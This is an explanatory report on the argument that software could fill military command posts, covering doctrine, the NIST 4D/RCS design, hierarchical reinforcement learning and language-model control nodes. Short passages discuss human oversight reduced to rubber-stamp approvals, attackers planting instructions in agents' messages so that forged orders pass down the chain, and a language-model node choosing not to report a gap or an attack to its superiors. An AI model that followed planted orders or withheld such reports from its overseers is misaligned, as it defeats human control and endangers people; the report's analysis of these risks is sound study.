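# Automated military command hierarchies and the decision-bandwidth argument

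## The proposal and the military terms it uses

Armed forces direct their members through a chain of command, the line of authority along which orders pass down and reports pass up. People fill the posts in this chain, from the colonel who directs captains down to the sergeant in charge of a dozen soldiers. Some officers and writers expect software to take over many of these posts, and a few expect it to take over nearly all. The result would be a software hierarchy, a chain of command in which software fills the control nodes. A control node is any point in the chain, human or software, that receives orders and reports and directs the units below it.

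Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, a column on an American blog about economics and politics, carried a compact version of the idea in March 2025 under the title "Armed Madhouse – The Rise of the Drones". A reader's comment beneath it names Haig Hovhaness as the writer, and someone signing as HH answers objections there. Most of the column is about drones as weapons. The case for automated command takes up one paragraph, which runs together five premises:

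1. Software can do what commanders do at every level of a force, taking orders from the level above and directing the level below.
2. An automated control node has greater decision bandwidth than a human one, meaning that it can make more decisions of a given quality in a given time.
3. Greater decision bandwidth makes the whole force more efficient and more flexible.
4. Competition pushes armed forces to adopt such a system, so that today's hybrid forces, in which people and drones fight together and people hold most command posts, gradually become drone-only forces.
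5. The resulting force acts with considerable autonomy but stays under high-level directives, human orders that set aims and limits for the whole force and leave the actions of its units open.

Hovhaness does not define bandwidth. This report adds the words "of a given quality" because the argument depends on them. A node that made twice as many decisions would be of little help if all of them were worse.

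Hovhaness gives no evidence that software can do commanders' work, that it would have more bandwidth, or that more bandwidth would improve a force. He sees no reason why software could not emulate the human hierarchy, takes the extra bandwidth for granted, and calls the gain in efficiency likely. He does give an argument for the pressure of competition, based on the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. If no person has to approve the strike, the steps take less time, and the faster side has the advantage. This is a reason to let a drone fire by itself, but it does not show that software should run a battalion. Hovhaness himself doubts that human directives at the top would reliably control adaptive software.

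### An order on its way down

In a hypothetical example, a battalion, several hundred soldiers under a lieutenant colonel, must keep an enemy force from crossing a river before morning. The battalion commander assigns one company to the road bridge and another to the bank south of it. The captain commanding the company at the bridge puts one platoon on the near bank and holds a second in reserve. The leader of the platoon on the bank sends a squad of about ten soldiers to a house overlooking the approach road, and the squad leader chooses a window for the machine gun.

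Each of these levels is an echelon, and the order becomes more specific at each one. An order about a river becomes an instruction about a window that nobody at battalion chose. Reports travel up the chain and get shorter along the way. The squad leader counts six trucks, the platoon leader adds what the other squads have seen, and the battalion commander hears that an enemy company is on the road. The *Command and Control Theory* chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps manual *MCDP 6* (1996), which the Corps still lists as current, describes the commander at each level as responding to orders from above and directing the level below. Hovhaness describes his software in much the same way.

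Larger units also have staffs of officers who gather information, draft plans and work out supplies. In Marine Corps doctrine, the staff is outside the chain of command and has no formal authority of its own. A planning officer may write every word of the river order, but it binds the companies only because the battalion commander issues it. Similarly, a program that drafts plans does a staff officer's job and does not change the commander's role.

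*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine on command and control, distinguishes the two terms, though soldiers usually use them together. Command is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Control is the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. The Army lists four elements of command (authority, responsibility, decision making and leadership) and holds that only an individual can command, not a headquarters. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so a colonel remains responsible for what a squad under their command does.

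By that definition, software cannot command, however well it plans. Hovhaness's claim is about function, so the definition does not refute it. He thinks software can do the deciding and directing, but someone would still have to hold the authority and bear the responsibility. The physical system would also remain. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* lists the components of a command and control system as people, processes, network and command posts. A software hierarchy would remove the people from most nodes and depend more heavily on the network.

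### When the plan fails

If the enemy ignores the bridge and puts boats in the water a kilometre to the south, a squad leader who knows only that he must hold the house will stay in it. If he also knows that the battalion wants nobody across the river, he can turn the gun on the boats or move. He needs the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when plans fail. The U.S. Army wants subordinates to understand the intent two echelons up, which for the squad leader means the captain's as well as the lieutenant's. It also tells them to depart from their orders when they cannot reach their commander or when a brief opportunity leaves no time to ask.

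Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. The Army traces it to the Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century and illustrates it with the landings in Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. No order could have covered the places where they landed, so small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby. German reports exaggerated their strength as much as tenfold.

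The Army gives two reasons for delegating in this way. No single person knows enough to make every important decision, and no single person can keep up with the number of decisions that combat demands. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, warned that a commander who keeps intervening multiplies his own tasks until he can no longer carry them out. He used this decision-bandwidth argument, more than a century before drones, to support spreading decisions among many people. Software that could handle far more decisions would weaken that argument but not the one about knowledge, because a fast planner at battalion would still have no information about the boats unless someone or something at the river sent it.

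Detailed command is at the other end of the scale. The commander keeps tight control, information goes up to the top, and exact orders come back down. The U.S. Marine Corps considers it slow and fragile, though suitable for some technical tasks. Its chapter opens with a remark by the historian Martin van Creveld that an organisation short of information can either process more of it or arrange itself to need less. Mission command aims to need less, while Hovhaness relies on processing more.

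Commanders also differ in their span of control, the number of subordinates they can direct. The Marine Corps' rule of thumb is three to seven, with fewer when the situation changes fast or the commander wants to be involved in the details. For example, the Corps entered the Second World War with rifle squads of nine, a leader and eight others, and found that leaders often could not direct eight individuals in combat. It added a new echelon, the fire team of four, which let the squad grow to thirteen.

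Each extra echelon adds delay, because information takes longer to move up or down. If every commander directs seven subordinates, three levels of commanders reach 343 units at the bottom, whereas reaching that many takes six levels if every commander directs three. If a control node could handle fifty drones, two levels of such nodes could direct 2,500. Any gain in bandwidth therefore directly affects how many echelons a force needs.

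### The OODA loop and earlier forecasts

Hovhaness takes his idea of speed from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. The notes to the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* trace this OODA loop to Boyd's "Patterns of Conflict" and another of his works. At the river, the platoon leader sees the boats (observe), works out that the trucks at the bridge were a feint (orient), chooses to call for the reserve (decide) and sends the message (act). The reserve moves, the enemy responds, and the cycle starts again. Every commander in the force runs such a loop at the same time, the squad leader perhaps in seconds and the colonel in an hour.

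In the Marine Corps' account, speed matters relative to the enemy's. A side that consistently cycles a little faster leaves its opponent reacting to situations that have already passed. The Corps adds that the action must be meaningful as well as rapid, and that commanders should sometimes wait. Hovhaness makes the stronger claim that, all other things being equal, the faster side wins. The proviso is important because a platoon leader who mistakes the boats for the feint gets through the loop just as quickly but leaves the reserve in the wrong place.

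Orienting is also where the Marine Corps' manual and Hovhaness disagree most plainly. In 1996 the manual stated flatly that turning knowledge into understanding takes judgment, a purely human skill beyond any artificial intelligence of the time. Hovhaness states the opposite about as flatly. The manual's claim was about the expert systems of the 1990s, so it cannot settle what software can do thirty years later.

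Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expected automation to speed up the observing, orienting and acting steps of the loop, while the decision would still need a human. They also feared that once a distant headquarters can watch a squad in real time, senior leaders may be tempted to direct the squad themselves and bypass everyone in between, which runs against mission command. Better technology would then concentrate decisions among a few people, whereas Hovhaness expects it to spread them through a hierarchy of machines.

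Forecasts that machines would outpace human commanders are much older than his column. Simonetti and Tripodi quote James Cartwright, a Marine Corps general, who predicted in 2007 that future decision cycles would last microseconds. They also cite a 2017 essay by John Allen, another Marine general, and Amir Husain on "hyperwar", fighting so fast that almost no human decisions remain in the loop. Other forecasts were about drones rather than command. Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025) says that people scoffed when its writer predicted, twelve years earlier, that drones would one day fight human opponents on their own.

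Kenneth Payne, of the Defence Studies Department at King's College London, came closest to the full proposal in an essay of December 2020. Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff had speculated about an army of 30,000 robots, and Payne asked who would lead them. Unlike Hovhaness, he gave reasons for expecting machines to do well. He argued that code is far easier to copy than pilots are to train, and that software is fast and finds patterns in huge amounts of noisy data. He then borrowed the concept of mosaic warfare from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In it, a tactical leader designs a package of forces for the fight at hand and pulls it forward from a common reserve. In Payne's version that leader is a machine, and it does not ask people for reinforcements because that would take too long.

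People stay at the top of Payne's scheme, where they turn political goals into military objectives and rules of engagement. The human commanders at brigade and division lose responsibilities to the machines in front of them and the strategists behind them, and may end up mostly looking after the reserve. Payne therefore automates the bottom of the chain and leaves the role of the middle uncertain, whereas Hovhaness has software copy every level. Payne also hedged much more, calling his vision speculative and far distant and likening the AI of his day, two years before the release of ChatGPT, to an abacus.

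### What counts as a software hierarchy

A force has a software hierarchy only if software holds posts on at least two echelons, one above the other. At each post, the software must take an order from above, turn it into different orders for several units below, and direct those units while they carry the orders out. Many military systems that people call autonomous do not meet these conditions.

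An autonomous weapon finds and attacks a target without further human input, but it doesn't direct anyone. Such weapons are old. One reader of the Naked Capitalism column pointed to the American Mark 24 torpedo of 1943, which could identify a submarine and home in on it, and concluded that an autonomous drone is a slow missile with smart guidance. This is a fair point about weapons, but it doesn't address the claim about command, because a torpedo doesn't give orders. Simonetti and Tripodi similarly distinguish autonomous weapons from autonomous warfare. They argue that autonomous warfare would require a general artificial intelligence able to coordinate many narrower ones, which in 2020 they thought unlikely in the near future.

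A swarm can also work without ranks. Forty drones could watch the river bank if each kept a set distance from its neighbours and moved over whenever one dropped out. They would coordinate, perhaps very well, though no drone could give another an order. Adding a program above them to decide which stretch of bank they watch would give the force one automated node. Adding a second program above that one, to divide the river among several swarms, would give it the beginnings of a software hierarchy.

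Advisory software stops short of that because a human commander issues the orders. It may suggest and rank three ways of defending the river, but the companies move only when the colonel orders them to. Orchestration software, which merges sensor reports, assigns tasks and coordinates many drones, is harder to classify. A single such program under a human captain automates one echelon of a hybrid force. If several echelons used this software, with each program tasking the next, it would amount to what Hovhaness describes.

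### Approval, supervision and a commander in a hurry

How much people decide is separate from how many posts software fills. Simonetti and Tripodi quote the usual scale from Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person. With a human "on the loop", it continues by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can step in. Plainer names for the first two are human approval, in which a person must agree before the system acts, and human supervision. Payne added the human "before the loop", who sets goals and limits in advance and then lets the machine operate on its own.

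These terms are harder to apply to a brigade, a force of several battalions, whose human commander receives a new plan from software every few minutes and approves each one within seconds. This formally counts as human approval, but the outcome is nearly the same as under supervision because every plan goes ahead. The two arrangements still differ if the commander falls asleep or the link to the headquarters fails, since a system that needs approval then stops while a supervised one carries on. The labels therefore indicate what happens when the person does not respond, but are a poor guide to how much thought went into an approval.

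A commander may be able to review a plan in seconds if it moves one group of drones to a second landing site, but he cannot even read a plan with sixty tasks for three battalions in that time, let alone compare it with an alternative or ask why it leaves the southern bank empty. A commander who sees the battlefield only through the software that wrote the plan has even more difficulty judging the plan, because he has no independent information to check it against.

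Joey Gagnard, a columnist, argues in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. The commander assigns a framework of authority, such as permission to search a defined area for the enemy or, where there are no civilians, to destroy targets in it, and remains responsible for whatever follows. On this view, the hurried brigade commander may have made the real decisions the evening before, when he set the areas, the forbidden targets and the losses he would accept. If so, his quick approvals are a formality, and the arrangement is closest to Payne's human before the loop. If he set no such limits, he still has the authority and the responsibility, but the machine makes the decisions.

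A brigade with a human commander could in practice be a software hierarchy if software also fills the battalion and company posts. Observers could check how often the commander rejects the software's plans. If he has never rejected one, the plans may have been excellent or he may have stopped reading them. Observers could find out which by giving him a deliberately bad plan during an exercise, without warning him.

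## How each level of a software hierarchy would direct the next

Hovhaness does not explain how one level of software would direct the next. Engineers at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked this out in detail more than twenty years before his column. They named their design 4D/RCS, after the Real-time Control System that NIST already used for robots and factory machines. Albus (1997), in *4-D/RCS*, set out the first version for Demo III, a U.S. Army programme of experimental unmanned ground vehicles. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002), in *4D/RCS*, extended it to a battalion for Future Combat Systems, an Army modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. 4D/RCS is probably still the fullest published design for a software hierarchy.

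The design uses the same kind of control node at every level, from the controller of a single motor up to the battalion headquarters. Either a person or a program can fill each node. In the 2002 illustration, people still command the battalion, companies and platoons from vehicles with workstations for four soldiers. Albus and colleagues also allow for a fully autonomous version under human supervision.

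### Inside a node

Each node has four parts. Sensory processing turns camera images, other signals and reports from below into objects and events. World modelling keeps the node's maps and its best estimate of the situation, and simulates the results of possible plans. Value judgment quantifies cost, risk and benefit. Behaviour generation takes the order from above, proposes plans and issues orders to the level below.

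Suppose a platoon node has to watch a valley. Behaviour generation proposes putting half the vehicles on each ridge, world modelling simulates the result, and value judgment scores it. The node keeps the plan if it scores higher than the best so far. It repeats this process until its planning time runs out, then starts to carry out the best plan while it looks for the next one. Meanwhile, each subordinate has an executor, a small program that compares the subordinate's progress with the plan and corrects minor differences without waiting for a new plan.

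An order contains at least six items: an action, the state it should achieve and a deadline, then the same three for the following task. A vehicle might have to reach a hilltop by 14:10 and then watch the road until 14:20. Having the next task lets it plan beyond the end of the current one. The order can also include a priority, an acceptable level of risk and the reason for the task, although the document's sample orders omit the reason. A node given one of those sample orders has only a goal and some numbers to go by, unlike a squad leader who understands the commander's intent and so knows why he is holding a house.

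Each subordinate reports its status and predicts where it will be at the deadline, so its superior can anticipate problems. Orders and status reports pass only between a node and its direct superior, but any node can ask any other for information. To suit different styles of command, a designer can either have the superior draw up every subordinate's schedule, which resembles detailed command, or let the subordinates negotiate with one another over jobs and resources.

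A node accepts only tasks on a fixed list. For a Demo III section, a group of a few vehicles, the list includes searching an area, screening another unit and setting up an observation post. If the node receives a task that is not on its list, or that it lacks the means to do, it reports that it can't do it and why. Albus and colleagues give example lists for the section and the levels below it, where tasks are easiest to list.

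The quality of a node's plans depends on what people have put into it. To plan a route, the node searches a map that assigns a penalty to crossing each patch of ground. If a commander enters that enemy contact is likely, open ground and roads get high penalties and the vehicles keep to the tree lines. If contact is unlikely, they take the road. Tactics are harder to plan because there are so many possible combinations. Searching them all was usually too slow for any level that had to replan more often than every few minutes, so those nodes choose from a library of plans prepared in advance.

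Most of what an officer would call judgment is therefore in that library and in the numbers used for value judgment. Albus wrote in 1997 that no computer program could reason and solve problems amid the complexities and uncertainties of a real battlefield. The 2002 design has a place for such a program but does not supply one. The design only partly supports Hovhaness's first premise, because it shows that a commander's work can be divided into well-defined functions but not that software performs them well.

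### Why higher levels plan further ahead

Albus and colleagues suggest the following figures for the eight levels of a battalion. The lowest three are inside a single vehicle.

| Level | What it directs | Looks ahead | Replans about every | Map reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | Individual motors | 0.05 s | 0.005 to 0.05 s | No map |
| Primitive | Steering, speed, camera pointing | 0.5 s | 0.05 s | 5 m |
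| Subsystem | Driving, observation or communications | 5 s | 0.5 s | 50 m |
| Vehicle | All subsystems of one vehicle | 50 s | 5 s | 500 m |
| Section | A few vehicles | 10 min | 50 s | 2 km |
| Platoon | 10 or more vehicles | 1 h | 5 min | 10 km |
| Company | 40 or more vehicles | 5 h | 30 min | 30 km |
| Battalion | 160 or more vehicles | 24 h | 2 h | 100 km |

One driving example in the same document gives the platoon two hours, but its other figures for the platoon are one hour.

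A battalion's plan has about as many steps as a motor controller's, typically five to ten, so a plan that covers more time must have longer steps. The battalion gives a company tasks that take about five hours, the company gives a platoon tasks of about an hour, and the platoon gives a section tasks of about ten minutes. The battalion node needs data on which roads are passable but not on where each ditch is. No node has to handle both a wide area and fine detail, which keeps its workload within limits. The design in effect assumes that computers, like officers, have limited decision bandwidth.

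A formula in the document estimates how many levels a force needs:

N = log_k (P_H / P_L)

Here P_H is the planning horizon at the top, P_L the horizon at the bottom, and k the number of steps in a typical plan. For a battalion, 24 hours divided by 0.05 seconds is about 1.7 million. Plans of ten steps would require a little over six levels, and plans of six steps would require eight, the number in the table. If nodes could handle plans of a hundred steps, about three levels would be enough. The formula concerns only time, so it does not determine how many vehicles one node could direct.

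Critics object that this kind of architecture plans on a model of the world, and that the world may change before anyone carries out the plan. The designers' answer is to replan early, usually after about a tenth of the plan's horizon, and to let the executors react faster still. At the section level, for example, an executor should respond within about two seconds, although a new plan takes up to fifty. This deals with a model that is slightly out of date, but helps much less if the model is wrong about something important, such as which side of the river the enemy is on.

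### A battalion loses one vehicle

Consider a hypothetical battalion of 160 unarmed vehicles with cameras, plus a support company, that has to watch a sector 20 km wide for 24 hours. Each camera can cover a stretch of at most 300 m. Before anything goes wrong, the orders go down as follows:

1. The battalion has four companies of 40. It gives two of them 10 km each for the first twelve hours and plans for the other two to relieve them.
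2. Each company on watch gives its four platoons 2.5 km each and arranges where they will meet the supply vehicles over the next five hours.
3. Each platoon has two sections of five vehicles. It gives each section 1,250 m and sets out their movements for the next hour.
4. Each section assigns five posts, one for every 250 m, and tells its vehicles when to reach them.
5. A vehicle plans the next 50 seconds of its drive to the post. Its driving subsystem finds a path around the obstacles over the next five seconds, the primitive level sets steering and speed for the next half second, and the servo level turns the wheels.

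One vehicle then slides into a ditch. In 4D/RCS, the lowest node that can fix an error does so, and a node passes up only errors it cannot fix. The servo node detects that the wheels are not turning as planned and adjusts the torque. When that fails, the primitive node tries a different steering angle and speed. The subsystem node plans a way to back out, and the vehicle node looks for another route. None of this works, and the camera shows only mud. The vehicle node reports to the section that it cannot reach its post and why.

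The section now has four vehicles, which can cover 1,200 m of its 1,250 m. It spreads them out at once and reports to the platoon that 50 m is uncovered. It cannot borrow a vehicle from the neighboring section, because the platoon commands both sections.

The platoon still has nine vehicles for 2,500 m, which is enough. It moves the boundary between the sections by 150 m, so that the weakened section watches 1,100 m and the other 1,400 m. Both sections replan, the weakened one giving each vehicle 275 m and the other 280 m. The platoon then reports to the company that nine vehicles are covering its whole stretch and one is in a ditch.

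The company doesn't change its platoons' orders. It has no vehicle that can pull another out of a ditch, so it passes the request up to the battalion. The battalion will next replan within two hours, and by then at the latest it tells the support company to send a recovery vehicle. The battalion's plan for the sector stays the same.

Further losses would require decisions at higher levels. If the same platoon lost a second vehicle, it could cover only 2,400 m and the company would have to move the boundary between platoons. A company on watch could lose six of its forty vehicles and still cover 10 km. After losing a seventh, it would be 100 m short, and the battalion would have to move the boundary between companies or bring in part of the relief early.

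Each level would direct the next largely by setting boundaries. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a paper on software that drafts military plans, requires a clearly defined area for each echelon. It warns that a simulation in which units of different companies mix no longer represents real combat.

The example also goes smoothly because coverage is easy to measure and divide. If an enemy had destroyed the vehicle, the platoon's calculation would be the same, but the battalion would need to know immediately. A node that reported only its coverage and number of vehicles would omit the most important fact, which is the attack. 4D/RCS can send events as well as errors up the chain, so a designer could prevent this omission by marking a suspected attack as urgent. But the designer would have to think of this in advance, whereas a lieutenant would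 report an attack even without a list of events to report.

### Nodes that learn from rewards

Designers can avoid writing every rule by letting the nodes learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does. In 1992 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed arranging such learners in a hierarchy, which they called "feudal" reinforcement learning. A manager sets tasks for the workers below it, which may in turn manage other workers. Dayan and Hinton tried the idea on a maze, where higher managers handled large regions and lower ones handled smaller regions inside them.

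"Feudal Reinforcement Learning" describes two rules that resemble a chain of command. A manager rewards its workers for doing what it asked, even if the request was a bad one. A manager also sees the situation only in as much detail as its own choices need. Under the first rule, a section that held its 1,100 m would earn its full reward even if the platoon had put the boundary in the wrong place. The section can then learn how to hold ground while the platoon learns where to put boundaries.

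Later work calls a manager's order an option, which specifies when the order may start, which worker policy carries it out and when it ends. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) applied this to simulated dogfights and compared it with higher military commands directing lower ones. A commander policy chose between worker policies for fighting and for escaping. The simulation was simple, since aircraft flew at a constant altitude and had perfect information about the enemy.

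Some of the same researchers then made the problem harder. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated F-16 and A-4 aircraft in three dimensions with a realistic flight model. They trained three worker policies in duels:

- Engage earns a reward for getting behind the enemy.
- Attack earns a reward for destroying the enemy, and more for doing so from behind.
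- Defend earns a reward for increasing its distance from the enemy.

The researchers then fixed these policies and trained commander policies in battles of three against three. A commander gains between 1 and 5 points when its aircraft destroys an enemy and loses 5 when the aircraft crashes or an enemy destroys it. The commander picks which of the three policies controls its aircraft and can choose again after at most fifteen steps of the lower level. The researchers report that the hierarchy improved learning efficiency and combat performance.

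Despite its name, the commander policy does the job of a pilot choosing a tactic. It runs separately for each aircraft, using information about that aircraft, its two nearest opponents and its nearest friend. No program assigns different tasks to the three aircraft, as a flight leader would. Sharing information during training may teach the aircraft to cooperate, but in flight the system is closer to a swarm than to a software hierarchy. The simulation also leaves out missiles. The commander can choose only among three policies, so it has the same limitation as a 4D/RCS node with a fixed list of tasks.

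### Language models as control nodes

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read an order in ordinary words and write orders for others, so the orders a node receives no longer have to come from a fixed list. A platoon node could accept an instruction no engineer had foreseen, such as watching the valley but staying away from the school. But it might also accept an order it misinterprets, where a 4D/RCS node would have replied that it could not do the task.

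*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) combines a language model with learned policies. The 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 directs two players in a computer game. About twice a second, it receives a text listing the players' health, their distance from the goal and any enemies in view. It then assigns each player one of four skills: move to the goal, fight, defend the goal from inside or retreat for medical supplies. Each skill had been trained separately by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps. Unlike the dogfight commander, this program directs several units at once, and it decides far more often than a section is meant to replan in 4D/RCS. But with two players and four skills, there are only sixteen possible combinations of orders, and the game supplies an accurate summary each time.

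At higher echelons, language models mostly draft plans. *IFPV* (2026) uses several language-model agents to write an operational plan that respects limits on space, resources and coordination between platforms. It then runs the plan against a simulated opponent and measures the result. A 4D/RCS node works in the same sequence, with one part proposing, another simulating and a third scoring. The language model replaces the library of prepared plans, the weakest part of the 2002 design. The scores still depend on how closely the simulated opponent resembles a real one.

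A language model could also respond to the lost vehicle by choosing which units should replan. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes another team's method for unexpected events in combat. The model receives the status of every agent and the importance and urgency of every task, then selects which agents and tasks need a new plan. In 4D/RCS, by contrast, the problem moves up until a node can solve it. Selecting the affected units directly could save time, but the model would need current information about every unit in one place.

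Speed is another difficulty, because a battle continues while a model writes its answer. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), which tests language models in war games, uses one program structure for turn-based games and another for real-time games, so that the model can keep pace. Its instructions recommend the OODA loop and add a step in which the model checks whether an action failed and, if so, tries again. An earlier test, *WGSR-Bench* (2025), rated language models' strategic reasoning as early-stage and used hand-written rules for the planning layer of its own war-game agent. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so that rating is a poor guide to current models' abilities.

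*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for the Brazilian armed forces in which a coordinating agent splits a request among specialist agents. One might assess a threat while another compares routes. A person must approve any recommendation that would affect operations or weapons. The system has no prototype, and its design adds no automated echelon because the specialists work much like a staff around one commander.

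Braga and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents did well on short tasks and much worse on long ones, because they planned badly, lost track of earlier information and accumulated errors. A hierarchy could reduce this problem, since each node makes a plan of only about ten steps. But the battalion node would have to keep track for days of which companies were tired, which roads were blocked and what commitments it had made to whom. Braga and colleagues also cite tests in which attackers impersonated agents or planted instructions in their messages, with success rates of up to 100 percent where safeguards were inadequate. A forged order at battalion level could pass down the chain of command to every vehicle.

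A language model also changes how a node decides whether to report a problem. A 4D/RCS executor compares an error with a tolerance an engineer has set. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that with language-model agents, the machine decides whether to ask a person for input. Even if the surrounding code contains a written rule about when to ask, the model has to interpret it. In the ditch example, a model might decide that a 50 m gap is unimportant and never mention it. A good sergeant might decide the same, but his lieutenant would have some experience of his judgment.

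### What researchers have shown at each echelon

The evidence is strongest at the lowest levels of the hierarchy, where software has already controlled individual vehicles and small groups. In the Demo III trials around 2001, unmanned ground vehicles with NIST's control system drove for miles over rough country, and the software also coordinated the movements of groups of vehicles. By 2002 NIST was connecting 4D/RCS to an Army combat simulation so that real or virtual vehicles could take part in exercises with tens or hundreds of others. Selmonaj and colleagues mention an older Lockheed Martin program that outperformed human pilots in simulated air combat.

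The best-known claim about software at the top of a force is a June 2024 South China Morning Post report that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built a "virtual commander". It replaced the highest commander in large computer war games, partly because senior officers were seldom available for enough of them. The researchers could adjust its temperament, and they limited its memory to imitate human forgetting. It was confined to the laboratory. Such a stand-in is useful for training and testing plans, but it does not show that software could run the headquarters below the commander.

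| Echelon | Published work | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Demo III cross-country driving (about 2001, history) | Hardware |
| Vehicle | Choice among three dogfighting policies, Selmonaj and colleagues (2025) | Simulation |
| Section | Demo III coordination of groups of vehicles (about 2001, history) | Hardware |
| Section | One language model directing two players, *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) | Computer game |
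| Platoon, company, battalion | Node specifications, Albus and colleagues (2002, history) | Design |
| Planning work, no fixed echelon | Plans tested against an opponent, *IFPV* (2026) | Simulation |
| Highest commander | Chinese virtual commander (2024, history) | War games |

None of these entries tests a software platoon that directs software sections, which in turn direct vehicles. The ditch example suggests how to run such a test. Researchers could give ten real vehicles and two levels of software a stretch of ground to watch, disable a vehicle without warning and record which node changed its plan. Then they could disable a second vehicle in a way that looked like an attack and check whether the report to the company mentioned it.

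## What decision bandwidth means and how to measure it

Defining decision bandwidth as decisions of a given quality in a given time is too vague to check the claim in Naked Capitalism that automated control nodes have more of it than human ones. The definition needs a test for quality, and it needs to separate the number of decisions made per hour from the delay in making each one.

The decision bandwidth of a control node can be measured as the largest number of decisions per hour it can make for a given number of subordinates, while keeping the average delay below a set limit and the share of good enough decisions at or above a set level. A platoon node might make 40 decisions an hour for ten vehicles, with an average delay of under two minutes and with experienced officers accepting 95 percent of its decisions. The measure includes delay because a node could otherwise reach a high hourly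 count by letting requests pile up and answering them in batches. It includes the number of subordinates because each vehicle is in its own situation, so forty requests from ten vehicles cover more situations than forty from one.

A decision-bandwidth figure applies to only one kind of decision. A node that reassigns 40 camera posts an hour might need half the night to decide whether the battalion should withdraw. The officers who grade the decisions should also judge them by the information available to the node at the time, since a sound decision can turn out badly.

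### Data links, reaction times and judgment

Engineers normally use "bandwidth" for the amount of data a link can carry per second. This communication bandwidth has little to do with how much anyone decides. An order to hold a bridge until six in the morning takes a few dozen characters, while video from forty drones can fill a link without leading to a single decision. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, makes the same distinction. It counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, which adding electrodes does not necessarily increase. Similarly, a battalion that doubles its radio capacity can receive twice as much video, but the same colonel still has to make the decisions.

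Figures for military software often measure the speed of a single decision. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites a simulation by students at the U.S. Military Academy in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. It also repeats a public claim that the Maven Smart System, an American targeting program, cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute. Both figures measure delay, not the number of targets that the same staff could have handled in an hour.

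A node can settle more requests per hour even when each one takes longer. Suppose an officer settles each request in five minutes, or twelve an hour. Ten copies of a program that needs ten minutes per request would settle sixty an hour, so each request would take twice as long but the node would get through five times as many. This works only while the requests are independent. Two copies dealing with different companies could each promise the same reserve unless they exchange messages. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *postmodern warfare* argues that computers can often coordinate far faster and more accurately than people, but that their coordination on a battlefield is neither perfect nor instant.

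Decision bandwidth is also different from good judgment. A general who makes one excellent decision a day has good judgment but very little bandwidth. The two interact, because decisions at a heavily loaded node may be worse. Matei and Reed cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

Matei and Reed propose four measures for command software: how much data arrives per minute, how long the software takes to make the data usable, how long it takes to go from detection to action, and how far users trust the results. They would gauge trust partly by how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations. Trust comes closest of the four to measuring quality, but as with the hurried brigade commander's approvals, a high adoption rate may mean only that nobody reads the recommendations.

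### How much people can decide

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes each key. A skilled typist hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing carries about 10 bits per second.

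Other activities give similar results. A champion who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second. A professional player of the war game StarCraft manages about 10, and people choosing between responses in simple experiments manage about 5. Reading is faster, at up to 45 bits per second, as is recognising objects, at up to 50. The senses collect about a billion bits per second.

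In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) found a lower limit of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the ability to select and prioritise information. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, then estimated the capacity from people's accuracy. The same approach would suit decision bandwidth, since it shows how decision quality changes as the load rises.

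Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, report that Sauerbrei and a co-author, Pruszynski, also argued in a published comment that unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. But Sauerbrei accepts the low estimate for conscious tasks, and a commander's decisions are mostly conscious.

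The roughness of the estimate is a bigger problem for the military argument. Zheng and Meister want to explain why the senses take in a hundred million times more information than behaviour puts out, so they can dismiss a tenfold discrepancy as nothing dramatic. In a headquarters, a tenfold difference could determine whether one officer can do the job.

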